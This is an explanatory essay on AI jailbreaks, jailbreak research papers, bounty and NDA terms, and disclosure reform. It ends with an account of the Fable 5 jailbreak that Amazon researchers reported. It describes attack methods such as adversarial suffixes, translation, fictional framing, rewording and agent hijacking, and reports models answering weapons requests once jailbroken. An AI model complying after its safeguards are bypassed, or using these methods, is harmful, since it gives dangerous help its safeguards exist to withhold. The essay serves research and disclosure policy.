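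Finders who mainly want priority could also prove they were first without releasing their prompt. On launch day they could post a hash of it, a short code that anyone can later check against the full text but can't use to reconstruct it. Galileo used anagrams for the same purpose. An independent tester would still have to confirm in private that the prompt worked. Pliny would presumably object to the secrecy, but a finder who cared only about being first would have no reason to.

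### Selling jailbreaks and unrestricted models

Companies that test AI systems for a living have a commercial reason to break a new model on launch day, as Calif did with the iPhone Duo. A successful jailbreak may take them little more than a few hours.

For customers, though, a launch-day jailbreak is a poor guide to a company's skill. If people can get nearly every language model past a refusal, as Anthropic says, doing so doesn't distinguish a good tester from a mediocre one. XBOW's place on the HackerOne leaderboard was a better guide, because outsiders had judged its reports.

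Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, sells a model that needs no jailbreak. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no". On 31 August 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3 with many of the usual safeguards removed. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the original open-weight model that month.

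### What users and attackers get

Most of what a jailbreak unlocks is fairly mild. Pliny's GPT-4o prompt let people generate explicit song lyrics and ask for a diagnosis from an X-ray. In the 2023 tests, models were most likely to comply with requests involving political lobbying, legal opinions and pornography. A jailbreak may help users who want a frank answer about their health or a contract, but it also removes the caution the company added because its model could be wrong.

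Attackers can gain more, and Shen and colleagues note that criminal services built on public models increasingly use jailbreak prompts. But someone who wants help with an ordinary scam can use an open model without safeguards, so a jailbreak offers them something new only if the protected model is better at the task than any unprotected one. A real bypass of Fable 5's classifiers would therefore have mattered far more than another jailbreak of an older chatbot.

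The jailbreak of GPT-OSS probably added little to the danger, even though the announcement featured a nerve agent. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI had therefore deliberately trained the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, tested it, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Pliny's post undermined OpenAI's claim that the models resisted jailbreaks, but not its conclusion about risk, which already assumed that the refusals would fail.

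Pliny and his supporters go further and say that guardrails do little good. According to a summary of *AI Cricket Sorting*, an Intelligent Machines podcast episode with him, every model can be jailbroken, extra safety layers often make models worse, and society should deal with the most pressing dangers in the real world. A would-be poisoner does still need chemicals and equipment, but an imperfect safeguard can also be useful. If a filter stops 90 of 100 people who want dangerous help, and the other ten use a jailbreak, the filter has still cut the number who get that help from 100 to ten. Posting a prompt that anyone can copy does harm in this example by letting some of the 90 through.

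How long a posted prompt stays useful depends on whether anyone adapts it. The earliest of the five most effective jailbreaks in the 2023 collection had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested fell to a success rate below 10%. The most effective ones still worked 48% of the time. Changing 5% of their words raised that rate to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%.

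These results fit what Pliny told VentureBeat six months later. He said people sometimes told him that a prompt had stopped working, but that it worked again after a few more tries or a couple of changed words. An old prompt may therefore fail for a casual user who copies it, but a determined attacker can probably fix it.

Those figures describe models from 2023, and a company can now add classifiers to a model on its own servers at any time, but not to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A prompt that works on someone's copy of GPT-OSS will keep working for as long as they have that copy.

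## Jailbreaks as academic papers

Pliny can announce a jailbreak with a screenshot, but academics write papers about theirs. The papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answered. A high rate is easy to state in an abstract and easy for others to cite. Posting the paper online before peer review secures the researchers' claim to be first.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first academic jailbreak to get wide attention. The researchers wrote a program, GCG, that searches for a string of characters that can be added to a forbidden request to make a model likely to answer it. They developed the strings on small open models, but many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots.

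The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One string worked on 47.4% of the test requests to GPT-3.5. The rate rose to 86.6% when the team tried several strings in turn and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. The same approach succeeded on only about 50% of requests to GPT-4, and the introduction gives a rate of 2.1% for Claude 2.

Many similar papers followed. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites 11 that claimed success rates near 100%. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found 2,782 publications from 2020 to 2024 on the security of language technology. That total includes defences and other kinds of attack, and it isn't broken down by year, so it can't show how fast jailbreak research grew.

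### Why attacks are easier to publish

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers in the bibliographies of 16 reviews of AI security. At security conferences and journals, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the largest AI conferences, there were slightly more defence papers. The totals depend heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. The review of guardrails against jailbreaks cited more defences than attacks, so the imbalance may not hold for jailbreaks.

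Zhang also explains why attacks are easier to publish than defences. An attack paper needs to show only one failure, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks without making the model less useful. Suppose that any attack has a 5% chance of beating any defence. A researcher who tries one attack on 20 defences has a 64% chance of at least one success to report, while someone who tests one defence against 20 attacks has only a 36% chance of stopping them all. Each new model also gives attackers a new target, and companies often keep their own defences secret.

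Universities hire and promote academics largely for their papers, so a wish for recognition is hard to separate from a wish for a job. Some researchers have other motives. Nicholas Carlini, one of Zou's co-authors, writes in *Why I attack* that he attacks systems because he enjoys it: "I'm motivated by solving puzzles". Many of the jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed gave the same reason.

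### Rando's case against more jailbreak papers

Javier Rando, a researcher at ETH Zurich, thinks most new jailbreak papers are no longer worth writing. Rando (2025), in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, argues as follows:

1. A model's refusal is a security feature, and a jailbreak is a way to test it.
2. The first jailbreak papers were valuable because they showed that refusals fail when someone changes the input. A few later ones introduced new ways to attack models at scale.
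3. Most papers since then have exploited a known weakness and reported a slightly higher success rate, perhaps 5% more on the same models.
4. These gains have little use even for testing, because researchers still test models with the original GCG and not its improved successors.
5. Patching one attack doesn't fix the underlying weakness, so little is learned when a small change to the attack beats the patch.

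Rando concludes that researchers should avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. He compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. He prefers the example of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory has room for. After the classic paper on exploiting them, academics made their names with new kinds of exploit or with defences rather than writing hundreds more papers about the same attack.

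He still sees a place for jailbreak papers in which researchers break a defence that its makers claim is robust, discover a new type of weakness, or study new kinds of system, such as agents and models that handle images as well as text. Another fictional scenario or way of encoding a request doesn't qualify.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Rando supports with examples, not a count. In a later version of the post, he answers three objections from colleagues. One is that researchers judge the importance of their own work poorly, and he replies that they should consult colleagues early. He largely accepts that incremental work trains people who may make breakthroughs later, but would rather they trained on more promising problems. He also accepts that commercial systems have become harder to break, but attributes most of this to extra components that outsiders can't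 inspect. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops that last point.

### The case for continuing

Attack research is one of the few ways outsiders can check a company's claims. Screenshots couldn't settle the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards, but a paper reporting attacks on them under stated conditions could have, and it would meet Rando's first criterion. New defences also need to be tested with new attacks, because someone who knows how a defence works may find a way around it that older attacks miss.

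Researchers who kept finding buffer overflows in particular products could report them to vendors and get CVE numbers, so they didn't need to write papers. People who find a model jailbreak have often lacked that option, so a paper may be their only way to get it on record. If AI companies offered an equivalent of the CVE catalogue, conferences could reject papers on routine jailbreaks without losing the information.

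Small variations do matter to users. Shen and colleagues found that changing 5% of the words made many old jailbreaks work again. But one study that measures this effect across many prompts is more useful than a separate paper for each variation, so their study supports Rando's position more than his critics'.

### How much help the jailbreaks gave

The race for high success rates also made the rates unreliable. Each team chose its own test questions and its own definition of success, and many counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success.

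Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result that translating requests into Scots Gaelic bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. The original paper showed the start of an answer that seemed to give bomb-making instructions. Souly's team read complete answers and found that they were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and that the bomb answer contained nothing anyone could act on.

The team then built a better test, StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden requests in six categories. A language model grades each answer. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer gets a mark from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and another for how convincing it is (c), which combine into a score from 0 to 1:

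(s + c − 2) / 8

An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.375, but keyword matching, which only checks for refusal phrases, would count it as a complete success.

To check StrongREJECT's grader, five paid labellers rated 1,361 answers on the same scale. On average, keyword matching scored answers 0.48 higher than the labellers did, and StrongREJECT only 0.01 higher. HarmBench, a rival test released at about the same time, did almost as well.

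Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on three models. On GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5, partly because jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable. The team showed this with Dolphin, a model with no safety training that answers forbidden requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's marks on ordinary exam questions.

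An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have averaged 0.95 on GPT-4o, so these results don't mean the models were safe. However, picking the highest of many scores also picks up some of the grader's mistakes. A high score also doesn't prove that an answer is dangerous. The team chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so the test doesn't show whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything they couldn't easily find.

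### Success rates in 2026

Better tests haven't made success rates comparable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight known attacks on three small open models with 50 requests and judged the results in three ways. The table gives averages across the three models for four of the attacks and for the unaltered requests.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
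|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Fictional scenario | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| No jailbreak | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the StrongREJECT criteria. In 31 of the 50 answers the team checked, the model had only translated the request back into English. The stricter methods also give different results from each other, and the team didn't validate its StrongREJECT grader against human ratings, so the last column may not show the true rates.

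The number of attempts affects the results as much as the grader does. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the fictional scenario. When the team gave the rewording attack fewer attempts and the fictional scenario more, the rewording attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional scenario's rose to 66%.

The team also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without a jailbreak. None succeeded when the model answered each request once, but when it answered each one 100 times, half succeeded at least once under the StrongREJECT criteria. One team member, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. A paper that allows its attack 100 attempts should therefore also allow the unaltered request 100 attempts.

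Nguyen and colleagues recommend that authors do this, define success precisely, and state how many attempts they allowed. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead rebuilds published attacks as code and runs them all under the same conditions. Its premise is that settings still vary substantially between papers and that peer review is too slow and coarse to catch results that others can't reproduce.

Some of the pressure to improve now comes from publishers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, warns authors that knowingly using a flawed measure without admitting its limits can count as a breach of scientific integrity (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024, *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*).

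### What authors release

Before publishing the GCG attack, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They then released the code and the test requests. They wrote that they avoided quoting full attack strings, but their appendix shows some. They also left detailed dangerous instructions out of some examples.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) gives three reasons for full disclosure: the method was simple, similar techniques had already been published, and any dedicated team would eventually have found it. Handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, so the researchers expected theirs to do little extra harm for the time being. They expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

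The warning to companies had some effect. By late August, about a month after publication, most providers had updated their models to block the attack, according to TechTalks' *Why universal adversarial attacks against LLMs are cause for concern* (2023). But blocking the known strings doesn't stop people from using the code to make new ones. A dedicated team might have developed the attack without the code, as the authors argued, but less skilled attackers gained a tool they couldn't have written.

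Defenders gained a standard test, which researchers still used in 2025. The attack also became much less effective on newer models. In the StrongREJECT tests, it worked well on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, perhaps because companies had trained their models against it.

Nguyen's team had an easier decision about publishing in 2026, since they introduced no new attack, reported only totals and reproduced no harmful answers. *Jailbreak Foundry* makes withholding code less useful, because others can rebuild an attack from a paper's description of it.

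Few authors in the field seem to have warned vendors. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology and found none that reported coordinated disclosure. Just over half didn't discuss ethics. Some authors may have contacted a company without saying so, and many attacked older models or ones they had trained themselves, where a warning would have achieved little.

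About 36% of the papers came without usable code. Lent and colleagues consider this a failing, because defenders have to rebuild the attack before they can test their defenses against it.

### Conference rules on disclosure

The ACL has required coordinated disclosure since 25 April 2025. Anyone with a new attack must try to contact the developers at least 30 days before publishing it anywhere, including as a preprint. Authors must record whom they contacted, how and when, and any reply. The rule doesn't cover a model that misbehaves without an attack. Breaches can lead to a public correction or, rarely, a retraction. Leon Derczynski, who had earlier interviewed jailbreakers with Inie, co-wrote both the rule and Lent's survey.

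The 30 days can overlap with peer review, so the rule needn't delay a conference paper. It does delay the preprint, and a rival could post the same attack first. In the publish-or-wait model, a researcher with no bounty to gain and a rival about every 222 days would be beaten during those 30 days about 13% of the time. That risk is small for most researchers, but it may be larger just after a popular model comes out, when many people are attacking it. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) presents credit for the researcher as part of the process, given when the details are published.

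USENIX Security, a leading security conference, relies more on authors' own judgement. For 2026 it required every submission to include an analysis of who might be affected by the research, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). Authors whose papers were accepted could instead justify a different approach to ethics. USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 only recommends an ethics appendix, though it requires one on open science. It also limits each author to seven submissions per cycle, which is too high a limit to discourage quick attack papers.

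## Paid jailbreak programmes and their secrecy terms

The ACL asks researchers to wait 30 days before publishing a new attack. Some AI companies want a much longer wait. Their bounty programmes offer up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, but finders must first sign an NDA that can stop them from ever publishing it. The companies also fund public contests, which can give finders more of the credit.

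### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model guarded by new classifiers. Participants had a week to pass eight levels, each requiring a detailed answer to a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader judged the answers. There was no prize at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

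The system held for five days. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. All of them had passed at least the first level, so the count probably leaves out people who tried and failed it. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, passed every level, but Anthropic accepted only one of their jailbreaks as clearly universal. It paid $55,000 in all, including $25,000 to the two finishers who had missed the advertised prizes. That averages about $15 per hour of work, though nearly all the participants received nothing.

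In an earlier private test, 183 people were offered up to $15,000 and spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, but found no universal jailbreak. The version they tested was stricter and refused too many harmless requests, so the result doesn't show that the public participants were more skilled. Anthropic points out that the public challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could see at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have blocked new attacks as they appeared.

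Afterwards Anthropic publicly credited the winners, who also received money. It described their methods in general terms but did not publish the prompts, so attackers got little they could use.

### Why Pliny dropped out

Pliny the Liberator took up Anthropic's challenge after people on Twitter urged him to. By his account, in the podcast that Web Directions transcribed, he had passed about four levels when a fault in the interface let him clear the rest by resubmitting the same answer. Anthropic fixed the fault, and he was back at the beginning. He asked what he would gain by starting over, and said he wouldn't take part "unless you open source the data", meaning the attacks that participants were writing for free. Anthropic added the prizes but didn't release the data, so he stayed out.

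Giving up money for recognition was one of the four signs of status competition, but Pliny gave up a chance at both. Wanting credit would have given him a reason to rejoin, though he couldn't be sure Anthropic would name the winners. He also gave up less than it seems by refusing, because he would have had to repeat his work and, as the best-known jailbreaker in the world, had more to lose from a public failure than anyone else.

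Still, the demand is consistent with his other choices. He helped run part of HackAPrompt, another jailbreaking competition, on condition that the data be open, and he says the organisers released it. He would also accept a delay before publication, which would give a company time to block the attacks.

His hacker collective, BT6, is more flexible. John V, who appeared on the podcast with him, said the group pushes for open data but will sign a contract that forbids it if that is the only way to work on the newest technology. They are "open source up until we can't be", he said. A company can therefore offer early access, as well as money, in return for secrecy.

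### Contests and arenas

OpenAI can't fix copies of GPT-OSS that people have already downloaded, so a temporary embargo on findings from its $500,000 challenge of August 2025 would make little sense. The company can only choose between keeping the findings secret permanently and publishing them.

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs jailbreaking contests all year on a platform called the Arena. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced the GCG attack. In October 2026 the company relaunched the Arena with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The contest involved hijacking AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web, by hiding instructions in the pages they read.

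Success in an arena is better evidence of skill than a screenshot, because many people attack the same models and the organiser checks the results. This evidence is most useful to people with no other credentials. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now offers training certificates and invites the best participants to join testing projects for its paying clients. The invitations Fredrikson described come from Gray Swan, which runs the Arena, so participants get work for the sponsors mainly through that company.

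Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. Participants must pass vetting and sign NDAs. The public contests help the company find people for this secret work, and it may need them. Kahn reports that about 15,000 people had joined the Arena's Discord channel, but Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep it engaged. In the first contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, but attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people can do it.

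### Biology bounties

The largest rewards for a single jailbreak are for biology. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. It repeated the offer for GPT-5 the following month. In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* kept the top reward at $25,000 but cut the questions to five. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's new maximum for a software flaw is much higher, at $172,000.

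Anthropic's offers have also risen, from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and now $35,000. Its current programme runs all year and gives participants free access to a copy of the newest model and its classifiers. One stated aim is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through a single legitimate channel.

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose participants from applicants and make them sign an NDA. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak without consent, "even resolved ones". Participants may say that the programme exists and that Anthropic selected them for it. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely.

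These terms limit recognition from other jailbreakers more than recognition from employers. A researcher can tell a prospective employer that Anthropic picked them, which is worth something even without details, but can't show other jailbreakers what they found or even claim to have found anything.

### The price of silence

Participants in paid jailbreak programmes must keep everything they find there secret, even if they win nothing. They sign before they know whether they will find a jailbreak, and the company then decides whether it qualifies. If a researcher has a 10% chance of winning $50,000, the offer is worth $5,000 on average. A researcher who values the right to publish their findings from the programme at more than that is better off not joining.

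The publish-or-wait model leads to the same conclusion. With its original numbers, publishing at once earns credit worth 10, while a bounty with a permanent NDA brings an expected payment worth 5 and no credit. A researcher who cared only about credit and money would not sign unless the company doubled the expected payment. It could do so by raising the bounty or by making it easier to predict which jailbreaks will qualify.

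NDAs tend to select for people who don't mind secrecy. There may be plenty of them, since the bounty hunters whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed ranked secrecy terms among their smallest annoyances. But a company that wants fewer jailbreaks on social media most needs to attract the people who post them for an audience, and those people have the most to lose by signing.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints

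The most detailed criticism comes from two people who test AI models for a living. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit that supports AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release. They make three main complaints in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026).

They object first that several companies offer no suitable way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. SpaceXAI instead directs people to an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

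The two suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a written record that the company knew of a danger could help somebody sue it. But a neglected inbox would produce the same silence, and one unanswered email isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

They also say that anyone outside the bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic has nowhere to report a biological, chemical or nuclear jailbreak safely, which is too strong in Anthropic's case. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form that anyone could use to report a universal jailbreak for biology. The page mentions no reward or terms for publication, so the form gives users some protection but finders little reason to use it.

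Their second complaint is that the NDAs permanently ban disclosure, which keeps the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies fix them. The ban may also stop a finder from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to send a separate report to every AI company affected.

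Anthropic sets deadlines for publishing the flaws it finds in other companies' software, but its biology bounty gives people who report jailbreaks no date after which they may publish them.

The third complaint is that companies grade the jailbreaks themselves, by rules that outsiders can't see. Anthropic awards its biology bounties on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a company has a reason to give severe jailbreaks low grades, because it likes to advertise that its models withstand testing. They don't document a case of a company cheating a researcher out of a bounty, but a secret rubric would make such a case hard to prove.

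The public challenge showed how much can depend on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic ruled that two of them clearly had not used a universal jailbreak. A third entrant's jailbreak was borderline, because it needed parts of one answer as input and substantial changes for some of the other questions. Anthropic's criteria were in the contest guidelines, and it publicly explained the borderline decision. Participants in a private bounty can't compare their results with anyone else's.

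Some jailbreakers seem to be staying away from these programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Others complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. These remarks come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how many good candidates the NDA puts off.

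### The companies' reasons

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a company has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks. Publishing a universal jailbreak for biology before a company can block it would make the method available to such groups.

Secrecy can also be useful after a fix, because a blocked prompt may work again with a few words changed. Publishing the test questions or classifier details would also help attackers, and Anthropic's NDA covers both.

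Neither reason applies to the bare facts. A finder could announce that they had found a universal jailbreak in a named model, and that the company took 40 days to block it, without helping anyone repeat the attack. The current NDAs also forbid this without the company's consent. This restriction mainly protects the company's reputation, although it might also keep attackers from learning that a search is worth their time.

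Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these tools, a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them describe a method or track the report. *FLARE-AI* adds that Google's reward programme does accept three of the four kinds of prompt attack that it defines, but sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere.

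Google has a point about fixes. FAR.AI combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested. If a model has 100 jailbreaks and the company blocks them one at a time, buying ten leaves 90. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If each of the ten reports also lets the company block five other jailbreaks, 40 remain.

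The number of jailbreaks left is therefore a good test of whether a bounty is worth the money. But even if Google is right that individual jailbreaks aren't worth buying, it could still offer a form for reporting how they work. Its researchers would learn from those reports what long-term work they need to do.

### An unpaid channel with fewer restrictions

Anthropic has tried a different arrangement for cybersecurity, an unpaid programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. It opened the programme after the US government restricted access to the model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Finders may tell other affected companies, and they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which gives finders some idea of how it will grade their work.

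| Channel | Who can report | Top reward | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Selected applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Selected applicants who sign an NDA | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
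| Clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Anyone who passes an identity check | A bounty paid by the AI companies | After a limited embargo, with credit |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biology because of outside pressure, not because hacking is less dangerous. The government's intervention had given the company a reason to show that it could handle reports well. But the two risks also differ in practice, because defenders can often patch software against a new hacking technique, while nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in 30 days. That justifies more caution about publishing biological details, but not about disclosing that a safeguard failed.

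In the publish-or-wait model, a finder who cares only about credit never gains by waiting without a bounty, because a rival may publish first. If the wait is 30 days and a rival publishes every 90 days on average, the expected value of the credit falls from 10 to about 7.2. The cyber programme is therefore likely to appeal to people who care about users, or who expect Anthropic and their peers to give credit based on the date of a private report. If many good reports arrive anyway, that would suggest that finders want permission to publish more than a fee.

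### A clearinghouse that pays and gives credit

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful answers, and to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also ask for public grading rules, an independent appeals process, and programmes that run all year and cover more kinds of harm.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. A finder would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies, and set a limited embargo while the companies worked on a fix. It would then pay the finder a bounty funded by the companies and help them publish with credit. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks it received for each model and how long the fixes took.

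This would remove most of the conflict between money and credit. If the date of the private report determined both, waiting would be worth 15 in the publish-or-wait model, compared with 10 for publishing at once, regardless of what rivals did during the embargo.

Some finders would still prefer the attention a launch-day post brings. Pliny wants the data as well as the credit, and the identity check would require him to tell the clearinghouse who he is. The arrangement would suit academics and job seekers better, since they mostly need a dated record with their name on it.

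The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it a target for theft. Companies that dislike its grades could stop paying for it, unless a law or pressure from competitors kept them paying.

In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) called for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to every company affected. In July 2026, Longpre and other researchers released FLARE-AI, a free website that does part of this. It turns a finder's answers into a standard report and can send it to several organisations at once. It requires only six answers and lets finders stay anonymous.

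FLARE-AI is better at helping finders work out whom to tell than at helping them get credit. It doesn't store reports centrally, so it is a poor target for thieves but can't later confirm who reported a jailbreak first. It also has no system of its own for publishing reports. But finders can download their report, so they could post a hash of it the same day and prove the date later.

They could also have the report sent to the CERT Coordination Center, the long-established go-between for software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre can issue CVE numbers and public notices for the AI flaws it receives this way. These would give jailbreakers the kind of permanent record other security researchers already have, though it is not yet clear how many jailbreaks the centre would consider suitable.

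*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) acknowledged that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch and delivered reports to only a few organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but doing so did not commit them to pay for reports or let finders publish.

### Changes since August 2026

The main changes companies have announced since Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article don't address their complaints. In November OpenAI raised its bounties and Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines, but both changes concerned software flaws. Gray Swan's relaunch gave jailbreakers more prize money and a better route into testing work, some of which is under NDA.

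The US government plans a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which seems to be for software. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Researchers can also set their own terms. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tells developers about universal jailbreaks and other severe flaws before publishing them, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* leaves the decision to publish with Transluce. An independent researcher could adopt the same policy without anyone's permission, but would get no bounty. The developer could also close their account, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

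## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and the withdrawal of the model

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and reported it privately to Anthropic, broadly in line with disclosure policies. The US government also learned of it, and three days after the model's launch Anthropic shut it off for everyone.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said it had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and met no objection. But the two sides already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Officials were also uneasy about how many organisations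 had access to Mythos, the less restricted model on which Fable is based. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

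Officials say they spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Soon after 5 p.m., the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

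US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. People had been able to use it for less than four days before the shutdown, which lasted more than 18 days.

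### What Amazon reported

After Fable 5 refused to review faulty code for security problems, the researchers asked it to repair the same code, and it did. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Some of the test code was open-source software with flaws that already had CVE numbers. The rest was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's repairs into scripts that tested whether the patches worked. Such a script can help attackers as well as defenders, since one way to test a patch is to try to exploit the flaw it is meant to fix.

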